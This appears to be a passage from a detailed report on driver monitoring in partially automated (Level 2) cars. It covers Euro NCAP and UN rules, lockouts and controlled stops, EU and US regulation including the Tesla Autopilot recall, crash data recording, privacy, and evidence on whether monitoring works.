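The protocol allows a carmaker to bring forward the collision warning and nothing else, but this makes up for less than half of the delay that a long glance into the car causes. In the simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, drivers took half a second longer to respond after long glances into the car than after short ones, and a car at 130 km/h travels 18 metres in that time.

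Still, compensating for a lapse has advantages over warning the driver about it. A driver who gets no chime has no reason to ignore the system or switch it off. The car can respond to glances away from the road that are too short or too ordinary for a warning, including mirror checks. Varying the support can also make the car less irritating for attentive drivers. Euro NCAP wants lane support to be more active when the driver is distracted, and lets carmakers reduce it, even to nothing, when the driver is watching the road.

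This approach also handles repeated glances away from the road, which single-look warnings miss. In his last five seconds, the San Antonio driver looked at the screen three times, with only brief looks at the road in between. A car built to Euro NCAP's rule would have become more sensitive at least 4 seconds before the impact and stayed that way, because the setting ends only after the driver has watched the road continuously for at least a second.

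But braking earlier would probably not have saved the Honda's driver, because the Ford's emergency braking never responded to the Honda. This is the main weakness of compensation in a Level 2 car. The driver is there to catch what the sensors miss, but earlier braking relies on the same sensors, so it adds the least protection when the automation fails and the car needs its driver.

Silently compensating for an inattentive driver also does nothing to regain the driver's attention. A warning at least shows that the car has detected the lapse. Without one, the driver gets the same lack of feedback that encouraged the lapse. If the car then brakes in time, the driver has more evidence that it can cope without them.

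Euro NCAP accepts some of this loss by letting a car that intervenes stop its distraction warnings once the driver has acknowledged the first one. Its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) goes further for partly automated driving. For each type of distraction, a carmaker can earn three quarters of the points if the car either warns or intervenes, and full marks if it does both. In principle, a Level 2 car could earn 15 of the 20 points for distraction without ever warning the driver about it, although the UN regulation would still require an eyes-on request wherever it applies. The interventions must suit the automation, for example by changing how the cruise control behaves, and the carmaker must demonstrate a safety benefit.

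Carmakers may also delay the warning for a long look away from the road while the car is in Level 2 mode, from 3 seconds to 4.5, for example. The delay must depend on the driving situation, and in at least one demanding situation, such as complex traffic, the warning must come as early as in manual driving. The argument for the delay is that the driver has more margin when the car is steering well. The drawback is that the driver who most needs reminding to supervise is reminded later than someone driving by hand.

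### Lockouts

A lockout depends on how many times the driver stops attending during a journey, whereas an escalation responds to each lapse separately. The UN regulation and Euro NCAP set very different minimums.

UNECE's rule requires a car to block the automation until the next start if the car has begun its stopping response more than once because the driver was disengaged for too long. The lockout may therefore not apply until the driver has twice ignored every alert for up to 18 seconds. A driver who looks up at the loudest alert every time can keep using the automation for the whole journey, unless the carmaker has chosen a stricter rule.

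Euro NCAP offers 4 bonus points for a stricter lockout, in which the car withholds its Level 2 mode for the rest of the journey after three distractions within a period of no more than 30 minutes. Euro NCAP caps the distraction score at 20 points, which carmakers can already reach without the lockout, so the bonus mainly helps them make up for weaknesses in detection or response.

The San Antonio crash happened in the 26th minute after the driver started the car, so the whole trip fits inside one 30-minute period. He had two alerts in the last half minute. If he had been distracted once earlier in the trip, the alert 8 seconds before the impact would have been his third, and the car would have begun to end the automation with nearly 900 feet left for him to take over. Having to steer might have made him see the Honda, or he might have spent those seconds looking down to find out why BlueCruise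 had switched off.

Lockouts should work best against lapses that drivers choose. A driver who knows that a third look at a phone will lock them out of the automation for a two-hour trip has a good reason to leave the phone alone. The same threat does little to deter a driver who is five minutes from their exit. It also does little to prevent mind-wandering, because drivers don't choose it and a gaze camera usually can't detect it.

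In the IIHS trial, group C spent about a third of its time doing other things with Pilot Assist and 15 to 19 percent when driving by hand. If the automation caused that difference, a locked-out driver would spend roughly half as much time distracted. But a driver who keeps texting after the lockout is worse off, because the car no longer holds the lane. Otherwise, a lockout probably removes little protection, since Cicchino's comparison found no lower crash rate for cars with partial automation.

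False alarms matter more when they can lead to a lockout. In the earlier made-up example, a car that warns after 3.5 seconds gives 30 false alarms in ten hours, or 1.5 in an average half hour. If they occur at random, about one half hour in five contains at least three, which is enough to lock out a driver who did nothing wrong. With a 5-second threshold, there are 3 false alarms in ten hours, and only about one half hour in 2,000 contains at least three. Euro NCAP reduces the problem by not counting looks at mirrors and instruments towards the lockout. A carmaker that wants both early warnings and a strict lockout still has to use different criteria for the two, for example by locking out only drivers who also ignored the warning.

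### Handing back control or stopping the car

A badly designed lockout could cause a crash. If the car stopped steering at the third lapse, it would hand over control when there was the most evidence that the driver was not looking. Euro NCAP says only that the lockout must happen "in a controllable manner".

Another of its rules carries a similar risk. If something blocks the monitoring camera, the car must end Level 2 mode within 10 seconds, even though it can no longer detect whether the driver is watching. The rule makes sense because otherwise covering the camera would be the easiest way to escape monitoring, but a driver who covers it to watch a film is also the one least ready to steer.

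UNECE avoids most of this problem by the order of its steps. The car first issues a direct control alert telling the driver to take over, and if the driver doesn't, it makes a controlled stop. The lockout prevents the driver from switching the automation back on, so it can wait until a person is steering or the car has stopped. A related rule on driver overrides suggests that the car should not stop steering while the driver's hands are off the wheel.

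Euro NCAP tests for this as well. On a straight track at 80 km/h, a test driver switches on the automation, says "hands off" and lets go of the wheel. The car may stop, its steering and cruise control may switch off, or it may not respond before the test driver runs out of track. Only a car that keeps steering and slows to a stop or a crawl earns the points.

The emergency function applies to manual driving too. If a driver who is steering by hand becomes unresponsive, the car must switch on its own steering and speed control before it stops. This automation requires a supervisor, and the driver can't supervise it. Using it is acceptable only because otherwise nobody would be driving the car.

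The controlled stop therefore addresses the worry about handing back control, but it creates a new hazard by leaving a stationary car on a fast road. Both Ford crashes killed drivers whose cars had stopped in a motorway lane at night. A car that stopped in the middle lane because its driver was asleep would expose the driver to the danger the Honda's driver faced in San Antonio, and would put everyone behind it at risk.

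Where the car stops therefore matters. Under the UN regulation, a car that can propose or start lane changes itself must be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane during an emergency stop on a highway, when this is possible and safe. A car without that feature may stop in its own lane. Euro NCAP gives 10 points for a controlled stop or crawl in any lane. It adds 3 points if the car moves one lane towards the slowest, 4 if it reaches the slowest lane across up to two lanes, or 5 if it reaches the emergency lane. A car that stops in the middle lane can still earn two thirds of the 15 points.

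If the driver has had a heart attack, stopping in the lane is probably still much better than continuing at 130 km/h with nobody in control. But stopping is more dangerous than getting a driver who is absorbed in a phone to look up, so the earlier alerts need to work well enough that the car rarely has to stop in the lane.

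## Making the requirement binding and testing cars against it

Driver monitoring costs money and can annoy customers, so carmakers have some reason to do as little as they can get away with. Several bodies with very different powers press them to do more.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What happens if a car falls short | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Safety Regulation | Every maker of new vehicles for the EU | No approval, so nobody can register it | Adopted in 2019; distraction warnings in all new vehicles from July 2026 |
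| UN Regulation No. 171 | In the EU, makers that fit a Level 2 system | No approval for the system | In force since September 2024; amended in 2026 |
| UN Regulation No. 183 | Depends on each country that applies it | No approval under the regulation | Adopted in March 2026 |
| Euro NCAP | Nobody | Fewer points and perhaps fewer stars | Protocols revised in October 2025 and July 2026 |
| IIHS ratings | Nobody | A published "poor" rating | First ratings in March 2024 |
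| US recall | The maker of a car with a safety defect | The maker must fix it free of charge | Over two years from investigation to recall in Tesla's case |
| NTSB recommendations | Nobody | Public criticism | Requests from 2017 still open in 2026 |

### European type approval

Before a carmaker can sell a model in the EU, a national authority must approve it as meeting the rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), known as the General Safety Regulation, requires all motor vehicles to have seven systems, including an advanced driver distraction warning (ADDW). The requirement applied to new vehicle types from 7 July 2024 and to every new vehicle from 7 July 2026. The European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026) announced the second stage a day after it began. In the two years between, carmakers could keep selling older models without the warning.

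Makers of small series have longer to comply. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) allows their vehicles onto the road without the warning until 7 July 2028. It also fully exempts small-series cars whose driver's seat reference point is no more than 45 centimetres above the ground, which covers some sports cars.

The duty covers all driving, so even a basic hatchback with no automation needs the warning. The European Commission notes that UN Regulation No. 171 applies only to cars with a Level 2 system, which no EU rule requires carmakers to offer.

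Type approval lets an authority stop a bad design before anyone drives it, but it does not change cars already on the road. The average car in the EU is about twelve years old, so most European drivers will not have the warning for years.

The EU's approach is spreading. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025), the UN forum on vehicle rules adopted UN Regulation No. 183, on distraction warnings, by 35 votes to none in March 2026, and adopted a regulation on drowsiness warnings at the same session. UN regulations let participating countries accept each other's approvals, but each country decides whether to make the equipment compulsory. The United States does not take part in this system.

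The new UN regulation is based on the EU's and, like it, covers prolonged looks away from the road but not accumulated short glances. Countries that adopt it will therefore have the same gap in their rules. If the Commission extends the EU rule by its July 2027 deadline, the UN regulation will need an amendment to match it.

### Points and ratings

Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) offers 30 points towards a car's safety rating, 25 for driver monitoring and 5 for controls that drivers can use without looking away for long.

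Cars that offer Level 2 must pass a further test to earn any of the 25 monitoring points in their safety rating. Euro NCAP's *Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) grades assisted driving separately, and a car needs at least half of the 25 points available in each of two parts. One covers driver monitoring. The other, driving collaboration, covers how easily the driver can steer against the automation and whether the automation then keeps helping. A car that falls short in either part loses all 25 monitoring points in its safety rating, however good its camera is, and even if buyers have to pay extra for the Level 2 system.

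The assisted driving grade itself runs from "entry" to "very good" and does not change a car's stars. It adds two scores out of 100. One is for safety backup, such as what the car does when a sensor fails. The other is assistance competence, which is the lower of two numbers:

assistance competence = min(vehicle assistance, driver engagement)

Suppose a car scores 90 for vehicle assistance, 55 for driver engagement and 70 for safety backup. The lower of the first two scores is added to the third, so its total is 125 out of 200, which is "moderate". If its engagement score rose to 90, the total would be 160, which is "very good". Better lane centring alone would not raise the total. The scoring applies Bainbridge's point about industrial plants, because a more capable system earns credit only if it also does more to keep the driver involved.

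Driver monitoring makes up only a quarter of the engagement score. The rest comes from driving collaboration, clear displays of what the automation is doing, and honest information for buyers. The system's name is worth up to 10 points, twice as much as detecting hands on the wheel. A name containing "assist" earns all 10, a neutral name earns 5, and a name containing "auto" or "pilot" earns none.

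In the United States, IIHS rates the safeguards on Level 2 systems from "good" to "poor". According to the NTSB, the tests check how accurately the car tracks the driver's head and eyes, and whether it reacts to a phone-shaped object in the driver's hand. In the first round, IIHS rated 11 of 14 systems "poor", two "marginal" and one, from Lexus, "acceptable". The NTSB remarks that IIHS rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other carmakers' systems, but the Mach-E's BlueCruise was still one of the 11 rated "poor".

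The US government also runs a new-car rating programme, which could reward monitoring without a new law. In 2022 NHTSA listed driver monitoring among the emerging technologies that the programme might cover over the next five to ten years, and the NTSB replied that such systems were "far from novel".

### Crash reports and recalls in the United States

US carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, and no standard covers driver monitoring. NHTSA's main tools apply after the cars are on sale. It collects crash reports, and it can seek a recall if a design amounts to a safety defect.

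Since July 2021 NHTSA has ordered carmakers to report certain crashes that involve Level 2 systems. By December 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85 percent of the total, according to the NTSB. The next highest figure was 99, and nine carmakers had reported fewer than 10 each. Level 2 systems are common on other brands too. Among 2023 models from nine large carmakers other than Tesla, 54 percent had lane centring.

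Some of the gap may reflect real differences in safety or use, but much of it probably comes from how the carmakers learn of crashes. Tesla's cars send data to the company over a mobile connection, which was the source for 83 percent of its reports. Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether the airbags had deployed, and Ford learned of the two crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia by chance. Carmakers that don't receive crash data automatically will look safer in the database than those that do. Automatic notification in all new Level 2 cars, as proposed in Recommendation H-26-2, would remove this advantage.

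The longest test of the recall route concerns Tesla's Autopilot. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2021, after Teslas had repeatedly hit emergency vehicles parked on highways, and widened it in June 2022. AgriNews (2023) reported that 322 crashes were under investigation and that some drivers found it easy to fool the car's check for hands on the wheel. Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths* reports that the agency reviewed 13 fatal crashes, in which 14 people died. Many of the crashes involved driver misuse, but NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls and warnings were, in some circumstances, insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. It also worried that the name "Autopilot" led drivers to expect too much, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

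On 12 December 2023 Tesla filed a recall that covered every model with any version of Autopilot. Electrek (2024) reported that Tesla rejected NHTSA's findings but agreed to add warnings. Tesla sent the cars a software update as the remedy. According to the filing, as quoted by Teslarati, the update would add more prominent visual alerts, a simpler way to switch Autosteer on and off, and extra checks on roads that Autosteer was not designed for. Drivers who repeatedly failed to supervise would eventually lose the use of Autosteer.

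NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened a recall query to examine whether the remedy was adequate. It knew of at least 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). Those crashes, among two million cars, don't show that the remedy failed, since the update may have prevented others.

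NHTSA's own tests are better evidence. When testers covered the driver-facing camera, they found no difference between the updated and older software in when the warnings began. The car probably falls back on steering torque when its camera is blocked. If so, covering the camera was enough to undo at least that part of the update.

Tesla had stated that drivers had to opt in to one part of the remedy and could later reverse it, Auto Dealer Today reported. A driver who likes using a phone at the wheel is unlikely to opt in to stricter supervision. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had released other updates that seemed related to the defect without including them in the recall.

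By the end of 2025 Tesla had installed the remedy on 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure doesn't measure whether the software is good enough, which is the subject of the query.

A recall can change cars that people already own, two million in this case, which the EU's rule cannot do. But NHTSA had no monitoring standard to hold Tesla to, so it had to use crashes to argue that the controls were inadequate, and then judge the remedy without an agreed measure of what was enough. With a standard, a laboratory could have tested the monitoring before Tesla sold any of the cars, for example by covering the camera in one of them.

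### China's mandatory standard

China's industry ministry has proposed a binding standard for Level 2 systems, which it calls combined driver assistance. It published a draft for comment in September 2025, about six months after a Xiaomi SU7 that had been using driver assistance crashed on a motorway and killed three people. The draft would require cars to detect when drivers take their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road, and would apply to new vehicle types from 2027.

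The Chinese draft sets one national minimum specifically for Level 2 systems, unlike the rules in the EU and the United States. The EU requires a distraction warning in all driving and leaves Level 2 to a UN regulation that other countries helped to write. US regulators wait for a defect before acting. In recommendation H-26-4, the NTSB asks NHTSA to set a similar minimum.

### Testing across different drivers

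A rule works only as well as the test used to enforce it, and driver monitoring is hard to test because the results depend on the person in the seat. A brake test can use one car and a dummy target, but a gaze tracker needs to be tested on different people and in different light, because it may work well for a tall young man in daylight and poorly for a short older woman at night.

Euro NCAP therefore relies mostly on a dossier of evidence from the carmaker on how the system performs. Its secretariat reviews the dossier and asks a laboratory to check several driver states before awarding the points. The system must work across the full range of each item below.

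| What varies | Range | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 16–18 to 80 | Must work |
| Body size | Small woman (5th percentile) to large man (95th percentile) | Must work |
| Skin | All six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, from palest to darkest | Must work |
| Gap between open eyelids | 6 to 12 mm | Must work |
| Light | 1 to 100,000 lux (night to bright day) | Must work |
| Glasses that pass over 70% of the camera's light | Including thick rims | Must work |
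| Sunglasses that pass under 15% | | Must tell the driver if it fails |
| Beards and face masks | | Must work |
| Hats, a fringe over the eyes, thick eyelash make-up, a hand at the top of the wheel | | Must tell the driver if it fails |
| Talking | | Must work |
| Eating, laughing, singing, smoking, rubbing the eyes | | Carmaker describes any effect |

The eyelid range shows why such a list matters. An opening of 6 millimetres can mean that one driver is wide awake and that another, whose eyes normally open 12 millimetres, is half asleep. A system with one fixed threshold for drowsiness would either repeatedly flag the first driver as drowsy or miss drowsiness in the second. The list also leaves out sunglasses that pass between 15 and 70 percent of the camera's light.

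The protocol requires systems to cover the whole range of each item but does not mention combinations. A system might handle dark skin, thick-rimmed glasses and dim light one at a time but fail when all three occur together.

The carmaker must also report the share of real lapses that the system detects. An average can hide a group of drivers for whom the system works poorly. If it catches 99 percent of lapses for nine drivers in ten and 50 percent for the tenth, the average is still about 94 percent. A high detection rate also means little without the rate of false alarms.

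Spot checks are too small to reliably reveal problems of this kind. If a system fails completely for one person in ten, and the laboratory tries it on five people chosen at random, it will work for all five 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). The laboratory would need to test 29 people to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one for whom it fails. A spot check can catch a carmaker whose claims are false for nearly everyone, and discourage others from making such claims. For smaller groups of drivers, the score depends on how honestly and carefully the carmaker prepared its dossier.

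EU type approval has the same structure. IIHS and other independent testers can buy a car and try to fool its driver monitoring system, but they can't easily recruit a representative sample of the population for each model either.

### Evasion and switching off

Drivers in laboratory tests follow instructions, but owners have months to discover how little input the monitoring system requires. A weight on the steering wheel can fool a torque sensor, so Euro NCAP gives no points for hands-on monitoring to systems that rely on torque alone.

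Under Euro NCAP's rules, a driver gains little by covering the camera, because the car must end Level 2 mode and keep it off until the camera has a view. If the driver has switched monitoring off for manual driving, turning on Level 2 must switch it back on.

Drivers have more freedom when they steer by hand, but Euro NCAP still requires monitoring to be on at the start of every journey. The driver must not be able to turn it off with a single quick press of a button or adjust its sensitivity. As with the EU's distraction warning, a determined driver can still switch the system off on every trip.

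Monitoring can also fail unintentionally, for example when a driver pulls a cap down against the sun. A driver who expects a warning from the car may look away more readily, so a monitor that stops working without warning could be worse than none. Euro NCAP requires the car to notify the driver of a failure by a visual or audible signal within 10 seconds. A visual message must then stay on or reappear every 10 minutes. The car may give the sound only once per journey, presumably to avoid annoying people who always wear dark glasses.

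The definitions leave a loophole in this duty. Euro NCAP calls a system "non-functional" only when all of it has stopped working, so one that can still track the driver's head but not the eyes is "degraded". Read literally, the protocol then requires neither the notification nor the end of Level 2 mode. A driver in very dark sunglasses could face forward, read a phone by moving only the eyes, and keep the automation running.

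### What the car records

Investigators can judge whether monitoring worked in a crash only if the car kept a record. The NTSB reports that large parts of the record were missing in both Ford crashes.

In San Antonio, the module that controlled BlueCruise recorded nothing of the crash, so the NTSB had no pictures from the forward camera and no data on what the automation had detected. Ford suggested the module had lost power. Photographs and police video showed the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash, so the car still had at least some power, and the investigators never found out why the module failed. The car also sent Ford a separate stream of data on its driving modes and speed, but that stream stopped five and a half minutes before impact.

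The Philadelphia car's module recorded the crash, but Ford had designed it to keep only two seconds from before the impact, too little to show how the car ahead had moved out of the lane. The images were also very low resolution. Neither car recorded whether the feature that adjusts speed to the posted limit was on, so the investigators had to infer it from the speed. The Philadelphia car called the emergency services automatically, but the data it sent to Ford with the call did not include whether BlueCruise was active.

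Nearly all new US cars can store crash data in an event data recorder, and federal rules specify what a recorder must capture if a car has one. In December 2024 NHTSA increased the required recording period before a crash from 5 seconds to 20 and the rate from 2 readings a second to 10. It added no requirement to record the use of automation, so a car can comply by storing 20 seconds of speed and braking without recording whether the driver or the automation was steering.

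The EU rule goes further. New types of car have needed a recorder since July 2022, and all new cars since July 2024. According to the NTSB, the recorder covers the 30 seconds before the crash. The EU requires it to store the state of all the car's safety systems as well as speed and braking. The law does not mention Level 2 by name, but the NTSB reasons that it covers Level 2 in effect, because the recorder must capture cruise control and lane steering.

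Recommendation H-26-3 would bring US cars closer to this. It calls for NHTSA to require all new Level 2 cars to record at least whether the automation was available, whether it was on or would not start, which alerts the driver received, and any faults in systems such as emergency braking and driver monitoring.

### Privacy and blame

A camera that films the driver's face on every journey raises privacy concerns. Insurers might want the footage to set premiums, employers to discipline drivers, and police to prosecute them. A driver who doesn't trust the carmaker has a legitimate reason to tape over the lens.

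The EU lets the car use the pictures but not keep them. Under its regulation, distraction and drowsiness warning systems may not continuously record data or retain more than they need for their purpose. They must process the data within a closed system, delete it immediately afterwards and never make it available to third parties. These limits barely affect the warning itself, since the car needs only the driver's present gaze and a short running count.

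The event data recorder has separate safeguards. The driver can't switch it off, but its data must be anonymous, and it must not store the last four digits of the car's identification number or anything else that reveals the owner. National authorities may obtain the data only for accident research and analysis.

These safeguards work better against mass surveillance than in individual cases. Investigators who take a recorder out of a wreck know whose car it was, even if the file omits identifying details. A court would have to decide whether "accident research and analysis" covers a prosecution before using the data against a driver. The deletion rule also applies to the warnings that the law requires, but it is less clear whether it covers a separate monitor that a carmaker builds for its Level 2 system. General data protection law would still apply to that monitor. Drivers have no practical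 way to check that the car has deleted the data.

Strict deletion also hurts drivers. If the San Antonio car had kept no gaze data, the NTSB would have known little beyond the two alerts. It would have lacked its best evidence that the monitoring was badly designed, which is the series of short looks that Ford's software classed as attentive. The gaze data showed that the driver was looking at a screen, but also that the car had failed to detect this.

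The second objection is that these records exist to blame the driver. The San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes give this some support, because in both, investigators had a longer record of what the driver was looking at than of what the car had detected. In San Antonio, the module that tracked the driver's eyes kept five seconds of data, while the module that tracked the road kept none. In Philadelphia, the driver module kept five seconds and the road module kept two.

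Recording more data would not correct this imbalance unless it was the right data. Under the minimum list in H-26-3, the San Antonio record would probably show that BlueCruise was on, had no faults and had alerted the driver twice. Its failure to respond to a stopped Honda would not count as a fault, because Ford had not designed it to handle that situation. Anyone who read only that record would conclude that the car had worked properly and that the driver had been careless despite its warnings.

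The list is a minimum, and NHTSA could add whether the sensors had detected the obstacle and how the monitor had classified the driver. The EU's recorder may already store some of this, because it must record relevant inputs to crash-avoidance systems.

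## Checking whether monitoring works, and what else the car needs

The claim that driver monitoring works can mean that it detects lapses, that it makes drivers supervise better, or that it prevents crashes. Each needs its own evidence, because a camera can detect every long look at a phone without making the driver pick it up less often, and a driver can watch the road and still crash, as more than a quarter of the drivers on Victor's test track did. There is less evidence that monitoring improves drivers' behaviour than that it detects lapses, and less still that it prevents crashes.

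### Detecting lapses

To find out how well a monitor detects lapses, researchers need their own record of what drivers were doing. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) analysed a month of driving by 14 people who were new to partial automation and covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot in a 2020 Tesla Model 3. Autopilot did not yet use the car's driver-facing camera, so it monitored drivers only through a steering torque sensor and their use of the controls. Annotators watched video of the ten seconds before and after each of 3,858 alerts and coded the driver's hands, eyes and other activities frame by frame.

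This study's figure of one first warning every 3.2 miles makes the drivers sound more careless than they were. Where the video showed their hands, 52 percent of the warnings that did not escalate came when the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel. Tesla's sensor needs a turning force, and a resting hand may not supply one. The share of these warnings given with a hand on the wheel fell from 80 percent in the first week to 43 percent in the fourth, apparently because drivers let go more often, which made the warnings more accurate.

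Drivers could also end a warning without looking up. They nudged the wheel by hand in 63 percent of cases and used the scroll buttons on the steering wheel in 14 percent. In 3 percent they moved the wheel with another part of the body, such as a knee.

The study can't show how many lapses the car missed, because the annotators coded only the periods around alerts. A driver who kept some force on the wheel while reading messages for a minute would not appear in the data. Carmakers report their gaze cameras' detection rates to Euro NCAP, but there seems to be no comparable independent study of how often the cameras miss lapses among ordinary owners.

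### Changing behaviour

Tesla's first warning was a silent message with a flashing blue light. If the driver didn't respond within about 15 seconds, the car added tones, then slowed down and withdrew Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Over the month, drivers got more of the first warnings and fewer of the later ones.

| Week | First warning only, per 1,000 miles | Escalated warnings, per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
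|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned the warning schedule and used the gaps in it. In the periods around first warnings, the share of time with both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. The shares of time spent on activities unrelated to driving and spent looking down or over the shoulder each rose by 9 points. Once a warning ended, drivers took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner than in week 1.

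The abstract also reports that people learned to respond faster, but the evidence for this is mixed. Drivers whose hands were off the wheel took 2.8 seconds to put one back in both the first week and the last. The first warnings became shorter by about 0.4 seconds. Perhaps drivers who already had a hand on the wheel were slower at first to realise that the car was prompting them to turn it.

The fall in escalated warnings could mean that drivers were supervising better, or that they had learned to satisfy the sensor before the warnings escalated. Their behaviour around the warnings fits the second explanation better. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, Alexandra Mueller calls the reminders very effective at changing behaviour, but IIHS acknowledges that their effect on safety is hard to measure. A short lapse is less dangerous than a long one,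 but if short lapses become frequent enough, the supervision between them gives little protection.

The first warning also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. During the warning, the share of time they spent looking at the road fell from 77 to 56 percent, while the share spent looking at the centre screen, where the message appears, rose from 12 to 32 percent. Afterwards, they looked at the road 74 percent of the time. Over a three-second warning, drivers therefore watched the road for more than half a second less. This supports the NTSB's view that the first alert should not be purely visual.

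Owners' attitudes may explain why drivers tolerate first warnings and avoid later ones. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli surveyed about 600 regular users of partial automation for *Habits attitudes and expectations of regular users of partial driving*, roughly 200 each from Cadillac, Nissan/Infiniti and Tesla. IIHS chose these makes because their designs differ, according to Fleet Management Weekly's *Many people treat partially automated vehicles as self driving*. Cadillac's Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, while the other two require hands on almost constantly. Many users found attention reminders only mildly annoying but strongly disliked lockouts. They also tended to believe that doing other things was safer with the automation on than when driving manually, so a reminder interrupts something they consider reasonable.

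Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, but this is weak evidence of deterrence because only four drivers had any lockouts, and one of them accounted for 12 of the 16. Three of the four tried to switch Autopilot back on after a lockout, two of them only two seconds later. Many owners in the survey misunderstood lockouts, including some whose cars had them.

The main weakness of the Tesla study is that every car gave the same reminders, so nobody knows how the drivers would have behaved without them. People may grow bolder in their first month with any new car. Only 14 drivers took part, 12 of them men. A carmaker could get a much better answer by sending different warning settings to randomly chosen cars, since many cars already receive software updates over a mobile connection.

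### Preventing crashes

None of the large crash studies isolates the effect of a camera that monitors the driver's gaze. The closest comparison is in *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025), by the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an IIHS affiliate that analyses insurance claims. The study uses 11.3 million years of insured driving to compare packages of features. The only difference between two of the packages was Driver Attention Alert, which estimates fatigue and suggests a break.

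Compared with cars that had none of the features, cars with the package but without the alert had 30 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and cars with both had 23 percent fewer. Claims for damage to the insured car were 16 percent lower without the alert and 13 percent lower with it. The smaller reductions with the alert probably mean that it has little effect, not that it causes crashes. It starts only after about 20 minutes at 41 to 86 mph, and it monitors the driver through the forward camera and other data about the car, not the driver's face. The cars that had it were also recent models, with few unequipped cars of the same age for comparison. The result provides little evidence about gaze monitoring.

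Subaru's DriverFocus would be a better subject, because its camera can also monitor the driver in ordinary driving. Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025), in *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, surveyed 3,475 owners, and 87 percent said they had it on for most or all of their trips. If these self-reports are roughly right, researchers could compare Subarus with and without the camera and be fairly sure that it was usually on in the cars that had it.

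Researchers have more thoroughly studied the broader question of whether cars with partial automation crash less than cars with crash avoidance alone. The partly automated cars had whatever monitoring their makers fitted, so the results reflect automation and monitoring together.

In an early bulletin, HLDI wrote that ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system, was preventing crashes. HLDI's 2021 analyses did not confirm this. Nissan Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking had 8 percent fewer property damage claims than Rogues without them, and adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT Assist brought no further reduction. BMWs with warning and braking had 13 percent fewer of these claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25 percent fewer. Adding lane centring brought no further reduction. The apparent gain from adaptive cruise control is doubtful, because those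 BMWs also had a better emergency braking system.

Insurance claims include car park scrapes and don't show the type of crash. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, therefore used police reports from 17 states to study the crashes that partial automation could plausibly prevent, in which the car hit a vehicle ahead or left its lane unintentionally. She counted these crashes per mile travelled, separately for limited-access roads such as interstates and for roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers rarely use the automation. The table gives the crash rate of cars with partial automation divided by that of cars with crash avoidance alone, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

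| Cars and crash type | Limited-access roads | Roads of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue, hitting a vehicle ahead | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan Rogue, leaving the lane | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, leaving the lane | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

The Rogues with partial automation crashed about a quarter less on the roads the system is meant for. But their advantage was at least as large on slow streets, so something other than the automation probably explains much of it. Better headlights may be part of the reason, because the difference in lane departures was larger in the dark. The people who paid extra for the system may also drive differently. Cicchino concludes that there is no convincing evidence of a safety benefit, and IIHS's president, David Harkey, compared partial automation to "power windows or heated seats" in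 an IIHS (2024) release.

The comparison with slow streets also has a weakness. Cicchino knew how far the cars travelled in total but not on which roads. If owners with the automation do 60 percent of their miles on motorways and other owners do 50 percent, but both groups drive equally well, the first group's crash rate per total mile will be 20 percent lower on other roads and 20 percent higher on motorways. This difference would make the study understate any real benefit of the automation.

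These studies also record whether a car has the system, not whether it was on. In a field study that Cicchino cites, drivers used Volvo's Pilot Assist for 8 to 20 percent of their miles on limited-access roads, depending on the version. If a system is on for 15 percent of those miles and halves the risk of a crash while it is on, the overall rate falls by only 7.5 percent. If it doubles the risk, the rate rises by 15 percent. Both changes fall within the confidence interval for the BMWs, so the BMW results do not rule out a substantial benefit or harm while the system is on.

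A later and much larger study reached a similar result for lane centring. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), from PARTS, a partnership in which NHTSA and carmakers pool data, covers 98 million cars from model years 2015 to 2023. It allows for differences in how much people drive by comparing each car's relevant crashes with control crashes that the feature should not affect. Lane departure warning and lane keeping assistance together cut single-vehicle road departures by 5.3 percent, and cars that also had lane centring had a 4.4 percent reduction. For crashes with moderate or worse injuries, the reductions were 9.2 and 10.6 percent. Only the cars with lane centring had a statistically significant reduction in fatal or serious crashes, of 12 percent, but the interval runs from 0.9 to 21.2 percent.

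Any overall safety benefit from partial automation is likely to be small. Cicchino calculates that in 2021 only 6 percent of police-reported US crashes were of the relevant types and happened on interstates. If drivers used partial automation for half their interstate miles, it could prevent at most about 3 percent of crashes, and crash avoidance systems already prevent some of those.

US crash reports don't fill the gap because they are incomplete and omit the miles driven with Level 2 automation on, which are needed to calculate a crash rate.

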